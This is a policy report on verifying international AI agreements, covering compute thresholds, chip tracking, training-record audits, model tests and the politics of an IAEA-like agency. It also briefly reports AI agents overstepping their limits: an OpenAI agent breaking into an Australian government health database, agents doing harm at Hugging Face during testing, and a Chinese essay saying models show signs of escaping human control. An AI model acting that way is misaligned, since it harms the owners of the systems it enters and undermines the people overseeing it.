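AI also has no agreed significant quantity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Only four would ban training above a particular amount of compute, and their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold disagreement compared with an eightfold one over plutonium. Physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody can yet calculate how much compute it takes to train a model that can, for example, design a pathogen.

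### Chips and chip factories

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these factories could register every new chip and track it to its data centre. For now, a secret factory would be too big and complicated to hide. Smuggling is more likely, and buyers have already evaded American export controls by going through third countries. A state outside the agreement could also develop its own chip industry over time.

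A register of new chips would miss those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners. Epoch had located only about 15% of the total in specific data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would identify most of the unknown owners but leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Many of these probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, so a million is an upper limit on the number of chips a secret project could have.

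Inspectors could check the location of a registered chip over the internet. A trusted server would send the chip a coded question and time the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 km from the server. Its owner can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. Ansari reports an estimate that such a system would cost under $1 million over several years, which is very little for an arms-control measure. The system would not show what the chip was computing.

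### Data centres

The cooling equipment of a large data centre is visible in satellite images. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an automatic classifier found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers commonly use as a unit of computing power. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container.

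The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the figure holds only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they thought one near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Even when inspectors find a site, they cannot tell from its electricity use whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari describes software that combined power use with network traffic and chip activity, and recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. But the data centres cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the method on an operator who disguises the work. A developer might also split a training run among several small sites. Start-ups have done this across continents over ordinary internet connections, with models of up to 10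 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but frontier models are much larger.

### Training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could learn what known chips had been doing:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of whatever part of a model is in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
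3. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer for the transcript that explains each snapshot.
4. Both sides repeat part of the training to confirm that the transcript really produces that snapshot.

A snapshot that no transcript can explain is evidence of an undeclared run. The inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. Suppose a tenth of a company's chips took part in a secret run, and each saved at least one snapshot. If the inspectors checked 44 chips at random, the chance of missing every chip involved would be 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. If only one chip in a hundred had taken part, they would need to check about 460 to be equally sure.

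The method fails if the owner can tamper with the software that takes the snapshots or invent a convincing transcript. Shavit described problems that still had to be solved to make it secure.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a check that resembles the IAEA's material accounting. Inspectors estimate how much computing a site has done from sensors that measure its chips' power use, then check that the declared work adds up to that total. A company could cheat by exaggerating how much compute its declared work needed. Suppose it declares that a training run occupied 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days, because the chips reached only 30% of their top speed. If they actually reached 40%, the run needed only 7.5 million chip-days, and the company had 2.5 million left for something secret. To catch this, inspectors must know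 how efficiently a given job should run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Other designs monitor network traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that intercept the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with what the developer declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole data centre and the outside world, so that only one link would need monitoring instead of thousands of chips. The recording would provide raw evidence, but inspectors would still need other methods to establish what the chips had computed.

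### Model tests

Testing a model is the most direct way to find out whether it can do something dangerous. In a brief described in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board lists a model's capabilities, its training and the conduct of its safety tests among the things verification should establish.

Developers could cheat on tests too. A company that knows the test questions can train its model to pass without making it any safer, so at least some of the questions must be secret. A company could also hand over a weaker model than the one it uses itself. Inspectors would therefore need the training records as well, to confirm that the model they were given came from the training run they were interested in.

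### A worked example

Suppose an agreement covers training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. How large a data centre would the inspectors be looking for? The answer depends on some assumptions:

- Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100 in the arithmetic commonly used for training.
- It reaches 40% of that speed in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data.
- It draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling.
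- The run lasts 100 days.
- Better methods reduce the compute needed for the same ability threefold every year.

At 40% use, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. The table also shows the same run on faster chips, similar to Nvidia's more recent Blackwell generation, that do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and draw 2 kilowatts each.

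| | H100-type chips | Blackwell-type chips | H100-type chips, two years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations needed | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-days | 2.9 million | 1.2 million | 320,000 |
| Chips for 100 days | 29,000 | 11,600 | 3,200 |
| Power | 40 megawatts | 23 megawatts | 4.5 megawatts |

The original run needs only about 0.14% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count, but it uses four times as much power as the smallest sites that the satellite study reliably found. If the compute needed for the same ability fell threefold a year, the run would take less than 10 megawatts after about 15 months. That rate is the least certain assumption. There is no agreed figure for 2026, and progress may be faster now that AI systems do some of the research. At tenfold a year, the run would take about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts after two years.

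The number of sites to inspect would grow quickly if inspections covered smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Even the higher figure is close to the number of facilities and other locations under IAEA safeguards, and Baker roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspecting AI data centres would be no higher than that of nuclear inspections. But the same 2023 estimate includes 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts, and developers have built many more data centres since then.

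An agency that monitored only the most advanced models could raise its compute threshold for inspection as developers built bigger ones, so it would always have just a few very large sites to inspect. If it wanted to prevent a particular danger, such as a model that can design a pathogen, it would have to lower the threshold as better methods reduced the compute needed to build one. OpenAI's 2023 proposal to track compute and energy is much better suited to monitoring the most advanced models.

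More chips also give inspectors less time. The 2.9 million chip-days take 100 days on 29,000 chips, but only ten days on 290,000 if the developer can keep that many working together efficiently. Shavit's inspections are meant to reveal a forbidden run from the past few months, so the model might be finished before inspectors discover the run. To stop a run before it finishes, inspectors would have to be at the data centre, or the developer would need approval before starting.

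### How far a strict treaty would have to go

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that accounts for falling compute needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

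With the assumptions above, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the limit should work well against forbidden runs. But the same chips would reach 10²² in about 18 days, so some training that requires approval could go unnoticed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Many universities and ordinary companies can afford that, so inspectors would have to cover far more than a few frontier developers.

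The draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, since these would let people do more with unmonitored chips. Enforcement would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Nuclear safeguards have no comparable ban on research. The ban follows from the aim of stopping superintelligence for decades, but it would bring the agency much closer to the kind of surveillance Altman says he fears.

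### Copies, later training and secrets

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can copy them as often as they like, which is impossible with plutonium. Shavit accepts that inspectors could not detect this copying and, on ethical grounds, rejects searching people's own computers for copies. Shavit instead proposes that inspectors concentrate on the training run, when the developer still needs thousands of chips, but this would not address models already in circulation.

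Training compute is also a less reliable measure of a model's capabilities than it used to be, because developers now get much of their progress from training after the initial run and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Ansari lists several ways this lets developers get around compute limits. They can improve an existing model with a small amount of extra training, teach a new model to imitate a larger one, expand a model after its first training run, or let a model use more compute when it answers.

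An agency could close some of these loopholes by counting every stage. The draft treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ operations for later training, a tenth of its main limit. But much of that training consists of the model attempting tasks over and over, and from outside this can look a lot like serving customers. Inspectors would need detailed records from the chips to tell them apart. (A limit on perplexity would miss this later training too.)

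Inspections just before release could come too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Tests would therefore have to start during training. Baker's example is a rule that training must stop if a model's hacking ability reaches a certain level. Inspectors could also check what a company runs internally. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification tools, suggests in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* letting a company prove that the model doing its internal research has passed agreed tests.

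Companies and governments will object that inspectors might steal their secrets. Baker points out that states accepted similar risks with nuclear weapons, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear bases were. But an inspector could steal a copy of an AI model that works as well as the original, which isn't possible with a missile.

Harack (2026) suggests in *AI Verification* that software could do most of the inspection. Both sides would examine a test program line by line, run it on the secret data inside a protected part of the chip, and see only the result. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this with private data from more than one organisation. The technique can also keep the inspectors' questions secret, which matters if a test about biological weapons itself contains dangerous knowledge.

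Harack thinks that existing technology is good enough for commercial models but might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For more sensitive work, Harack describes a very secure data centre that both sides oversee. The developer would first record coded fingerprints of its data and programs, then bring the originals to the centre for checking. Substituting different files would change the fingerprints. Harack, Trager and colleagues had already set out this design in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), but someone would have to build the centre and persuade both governments to trust it.

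### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Anyone trying to cheat would have to get past all six. The layers that rely on people could start soon, though how well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. The technical layers need much more work before they could stop a state determined to evade them.

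| Method | Available now | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits to known data centres | Inspectors could start once they had permission | Enough staff for continuous monitoring |
| Satellite images and power data | Can find most large sites that nobody has hidden | A reliable way to find small or hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Simple, with precedents | Evidence of how often they would expose cheating |
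| Network taps and repeated training | Small pilot projects | Proof that they work on large, uncooperative sites |
| Compute meters inside chips | Basic counters in the H100, designed for debugging | Secure designs, then years of production |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Protocols on paper and early research | A secure method that works at frontier scale |

Ansari found that the methods a treaty most needs are the least developed. For example, by one estimate, secure controls inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If manufacturers had started in 2026, the controls would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034, several years after Altman's date for early superintelligence.

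Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that giving inspectors physical access to data centres can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty likewise starts with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips. Such access is more intrusive than a meter, and companies would probably resist it more.

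*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examined 24 of the IAEA's tools to see which might work for AI. A shared database of public information was among the easiest to set up, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies came next. A complete inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest equivalent to a nuclear declaration, was much less feasible. Companies already know what they own, but no international body has the power to make them report it.

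Demand for these tools has grown inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said the world did not yet have the means to deliberately slow AI research if necessary, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

Some of the engineering has begun. Amodo is testing network taps and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A start-up called Lucid Computing runs racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring on them and publishes the results, including failures. The training run in the worked example would need 29,000 chips, many hundreds of times the number in a rack.

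## Would states create such an agency, and could it act quickly?

Inspectors can visit a data centre only with permission from governments. After the first atomic bombs, governments took twelve years to set up the IAEA and much longer to give it the inspection rights it has today.

### How the IAEA came about

The first attempt to create an international nuclear agency failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would have managed every installation that could produce nuclear weapons, inspected peaceful research and punished violators, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The Baruch Plan did not set a date for the United States to destroy its own bombs. The Soviet Union, which had none yet, saw this as an American monopoly and blocked the plan. That year Congress also passed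 the McMahon Act, which restricted other countries' access to American nuclear information. The monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in 1949.

President Eisenhower instead proposed, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN on 8 December 1953, that governments contribute nuclear material to an agency, which would help other countries use it for electricity, medicine and farming. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the use of nuclear weapons first, so the United States began drafting a statute with its allies while still talking to Moscow. The US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* covers both sets of talks. By early 1956 Soviet and Indian diplomats had joined the drafting, and the statute came into force on 29 July 1957.

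The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* calls it an "incredible feat" that the agency was created in four years while the world was split into opposing blocs. This was possible partly because both superpowers already had the bomb and neither wanted many other countries to get it. Those countries received reactors, training and materials in return for accepting checks, and the agency required little of them at first.

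Comprehensive inspections came with the NPT, which took effect in March 1970. In exchange, the treaty recognised the right of states without nuclear weapons to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the five nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in defeated Iraq uncovered a weapons programme that routine safeguards had missed, and stronger inspection rights followed in 1997. Counting from 1945, it took 12 years to create the agency, 25 to introduce comprehensive inspections, and 52 to give inspectors better tools for finding undeclared sites. In February 2026 Altman thought early superintelligence might be a couple of years away.

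The United States leads in AI and wants to stay ahead, which makes its position more like that of 1946 than 1953. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. These controls resemble the McMahon Act, which kept nuclear technology from other countries, more than Atoms for Peace, which traded it for inspections. American officials offer AI technology to friendly countries, as Kratsios did in New Delhi, but they do not ask for inspections in return.

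### India outside the NPT

India helped draft the IAEA's statute but never signed the NPT. Its governments have objected to the treaty's special treatment of the five nuclear-weapon states. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on stricter conditions for nuclear sales. India was then largely shut out of nuclear trade for decades.

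The group made an exception for India in 2008, after India reached a deal with the United States. India put the reactors it classed as civilian under IAEA safeguards and kept its military ones outside. It got access to foreign fuel and reactors without giving up its weapons or joining the treaty.

Altman named the IAEA as a model while speaking in New Delhi. India belongs to the agency but rejects the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for most of the agency's inspections. India would probably object again if an AI agreement let the United States and China keep systems that every other country had to forgo. Other governments could conclude from India's experience that a large enough country can hold out and get better terms later.

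The 1974 test also suggests that an AI agency that gave poorer countries compute and models in exchange for inspections might help some of them build what it was supposed to prevent.

### How quickly the IAEA dealt with Iran

Altman especially wanted an agency that could respond rapidly. The UN imposed sanctions more than four years after the IAEA learned of Iran's secret nuclear sites.

| Date | What happened | Months since exposure |
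| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2002 | An Iranian exile group reveals undeclared sites at Natanz and Arak | 0 |
| February 2003 | The IAEA's Director General visits Natanz | 6 |
| November 2003 | The agency reports that Iran has hidden nuclear work for many years; the Board criticises Iran but does not find non-compliance | 15 |
| September 2005 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance | 37 |
| February 2006 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council | 42 |
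| July 2006 | The Council orders Iran to stop enriching uranium | 47 |
| December 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions | 52 |

A developer that needs 100 days for a training run could have completed almost 16 of them, one after another, in that time.

The inspectors caused only part of the delay. The rules that applied to Iran in 2002 did not require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so building Natanz in secret was not in itself a breach. To establish a breach, the inspectors had to show that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material, and they had shown this by November 2003.

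For the next 22 months, Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran, which agreed to suspend enrichment, and they held back a referral to the Security Council as a threat. Iran restarted part of its programme in August 2005, and the Board found it in non-compliance the following month. The delay was deliberate, and it was defensible because Iran did much less enrichment during the talks than it might have otherwise.

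The IAEA moved much faster with North Korea. In February 1993 the Director General asked to inspect two sites where he suspected the country was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 1 April, less than two months after the request, the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. But an agency's speed is of limited use if the governments behind it cannot agree on what to do next, and the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

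### What would let an AI body act in days

An AI body would have to learn of a problem before it could act. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics, but the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported. The prime minister disclosed the breach on the day Altman addressed the Security Council, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A duty on the company to report the breach within hours would have helped Australia during those three months, but faster voting would not have.

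States have quickly agreed to a similar duty before. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a country to warn others, directly or through the IAEA, of an accident that could spread radiation across its borders. The convention was in force by the end of October. Countries could accept it easily because it only required them to share information and they had just seen why they needed it.

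Stopping a dangerous project is harder, since members may disagree while the project continues. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance that a measure takes effect unless they vote against it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a rule for surprise inspections. Any member can demand an inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to block it within 12 hours. But no member has ever demanded one, perhaps because governments fear that their rivals would do the same to them.

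The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a similar arrangement for sanctions. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this, because a veto would only have defeated the resolution that would have kept the sanctions suspended. Both countries rejected the return of the sanctions and said they would not apply them.

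Thirty days is much better than 52 months, but both rules worked only because negotiators had agreed on them beforehand. An AI version would also need a trigger that is quick to recognise. Experts could argue for weeks about whether a model has a "dangerous capability", but they could usually establish within days whether an agent had broken into someone else's computers.

The body would then need someone to carry out its decision, because only the company that runs a model, or the government of the country where the computers are, can switch the model off. An international order to stop would need national laws behind it, above all in the United States, where Congress had not passed such a law by December 2026. The same powers would make mistakes more harmful. A company could lose months of work to a false alarm, and a government might raise one to hold back a competitor.

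### What Trump has said

Donald Trump changed his tone about the dangers of AI several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that it would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, he wanted everything about AI development to stay exactly as it was, according to n-tv's *China und USA richten Hotline für KI-Vorfälle ein* (2026). On 4 October he nonetheless announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", which he thinks makes the technology sound fake. His officials use it for AI in general, not only for systems far more capable than people.)

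In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

These statements differ mainly on whether AI is dangerous and whether the United States should do something about it at home. Trump has been much more consistent in opposing international control. His government went further in September, when it used its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to ask the other members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that this would rule out bodies that could later write rules of any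 kind. Altman attended the meeting in North Carolina where American officials made the request, less than seven months after saying the world might need an international AI agency. Canada planned to argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September, Trump and Xi did agree to set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry had confirmed the channel. Ahead of the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation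 and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then "major military actions". Armed forces already use software to make many small decisions quickly, so a promise limited to major actions would be easier to keep but would not cover most military AI.

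This is the closest thing to the rapid response Altman asked for, and the two governments that matter most have accepted it. But it has no staff or inspectors, and each government decides what to tell the other. Each would also have to learn about an incident from its own companies, and in the Australian case that took three months.

The United States and the Soviet Union also began modestly. They set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and were working together on the NPT a few years later. Leaders who can warn each other about an accident may find it easier to discuss how to prevent one, though the hotline did not cause the treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

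### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He presented it as a way to share AI's benefits and bring national rules and standards closer together, which is similar to the promotional half of the IAEA's work, but the proposal did not include inspections.

By November 2026, official Chinese writing about AI's dangers had become much more alarming. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion (recursive self-improvement that runs out of control) could threaten humanity's survival. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear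 in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

A government that believes this has a reason to want inspections, but it may also have a reason to get ahead. China gives up little by supporting global governance while the United States refuses it, and neither the essay nor Li's proposal included an offer to let foreigners into Chinese data centres. An American offer of mutual inspections would be the best test of China's position.

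### The Security Council and the UN's new bodies

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation reports. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Lack of awareness is no longer the main obstacle to creating an agency.

At the Security Council's meeting on 23 September, where Altman spoke, countries still disagreed about how to govern AI. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted countries to make common rules within the UN and said that AI should not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the world could get AI's full benefits only with regulation. Russia wanted each country to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for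 the Chinese state news agency. Kratsios warned that dialogue about AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three of the five countries with vetoes therefore wanted some form of shared governance, if China's calls for it are sincere, but either Russia or the United States could block a binding resolution.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most IAEA-like suggestion that day. He asked for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. That is sensible, since most countries have already renounced those weapons. But such a ban would be hard to verify, because the existing treaty against biological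 weapons has never had an inspectorate.

The UN can offer advice and a place to talk. Its scientific panel on AI assesses existing research but cannot demand a company's records. The panel can work fairly quickly. It had published a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face by the time the General Assembly opened in September, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change usually takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment.

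The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets annually, next in New York. Its chairs summarise the discussion, but nobody has to act on the summary. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. They give small countries a say that they would not have in talks between the United States and China, but neither could respond to an emergency.

### Britain's proposed compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that countries had to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

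He was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (quoted in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems (reported in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

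Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would call for incident reports, independent safety checks and the ability of humans to intervene, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The compact would include an important part of what the IAEA does if independent checkers could enter a company's premises, but it would be closer to an ordinary audit if the company chose and paid them.

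The G20 includes the United States, China and India, but it works by consensus and cannot compel its members. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles to it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Britain has meanwhile put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is risky because Britain could end up with neither if the G20 fails to agree.

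### Other models for an AI institution

An inspectorate is one of several kinds of body that states could create. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) considers four: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and help countries apply them, a joint project to develop and share advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), lists emergency response separately from enforcing rules. Altman combined coordination and rapid response in one sentence, but different organisations could do the two jobs.

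| Function | Existing example | What an AI version could do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | IAEA | Check what developers are training | Needs American and Chinese consent |
| Technical standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | Agree on tests and on what counts as an incident | Countries can opt out |
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Advise governments on risks | No right to see companies' models |
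| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Work on safety methods that everyone can use | Expensive, and needs access to frontier models |
| Coalition of willing states | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Set common conditions for trade | Little control over countries that stay out |

The United States helps enforce international aviation standards by checking whether other governments meet them and restricting flights by airlines from those that do not. The International Civil Aviation Organization cannot fine anybody, and a country may depart from a standard if it notifies the organization. Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar system for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would certify governments, not companies, and members would refuse to trade in AI products with countries that failed certification. This would give governments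 a reason to join, and inspectors would not have to visit every data centre. The system depends on the largest market taking part, as the United States did in aviation.

Ho and colleagues also pointed out that reliable standards are hard to write while AI is progressing so fast, and that countries have little incentive to adopt them if they disagree about the risks. The first problem has become worse since 2023, but the second has eased somewhat now that American and Chinese officials at least discuss the same incidents.

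A joint laboratory would need more than $3 billion, the size of the fund that Guterres requested in New Delhi, to build a frontier model. It could do useful safety research with that budget, but Ho and colleagues warn that it would have trouble getting access to the companies' models, which it would need to test its methods.

A coalition can start before everyone agrees. Seven exporting countries were enough to start the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because they sold most of what a buyer would need. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes growing interest in cooperation among middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China. A few of them have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines every advanced chip factory needs, and the European Union can already restrict models sold in its market. But using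 that leverage against American companies would risk American retaliation.

Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, think that competition between the great powers makes a new central institution unrealistic, and would rather strengthen existing organisations and get them to work together. Events in 2026 mostly support them. States reached small agreements, and the UN panel and the incident channel each do one part of an agency's job. However, no one in such a patchwork can check whether a developer is telling the truth.

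### Would an agency concentrate power?

Large governments and the leading AI companies would have reason to seek control of any agency that can decide who may build the most powerful AI. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greatest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI, which a strict agency might limit.

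Nuclear history gives this objection some support. The Soviet Union opposed the Baruch Plan because it would have had to accept inspections while the Americans still had their bombs. The NPT has preserved the privileges of five countries for more than half a century, although they promised to negotiate on disarmament. A rule that froze AI at its present level would likewise favour whoever is ahead today.

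Supporters of an agency can reply that power is already concentrated. Without an agency, a few companies decide how fast to develop AI and what risks everyone else should run, and two governments have most of the influence over those companies. An agency that only inspects would not own any models, and critics of the IAEA more often complain that it is too weak than that it is too powerful.

The reply works better for some designs than for others. A scientific panel has hardly any power to abuse, while a joint project that merged the leading developers would have more than any company does now. An inspectorate's power would fall between the two, depending on whether it could order developers to stop. According to Stanciuc, Altman told the Council that common standards should not lock in the leading companies and should support both open and closed developers.

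Treating countries equally is harder, but the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for it than the NPT. All its members, including the United States, Russia and China, had to declare their chemical weapons, destroy them and accept inspectors. An AI agreement on those terms would address much of India's old complaint about the NPT. Members could also limit the agency's emergency powers to a few months at a time, so that an order to stop would lapse unless they voted to renew it.
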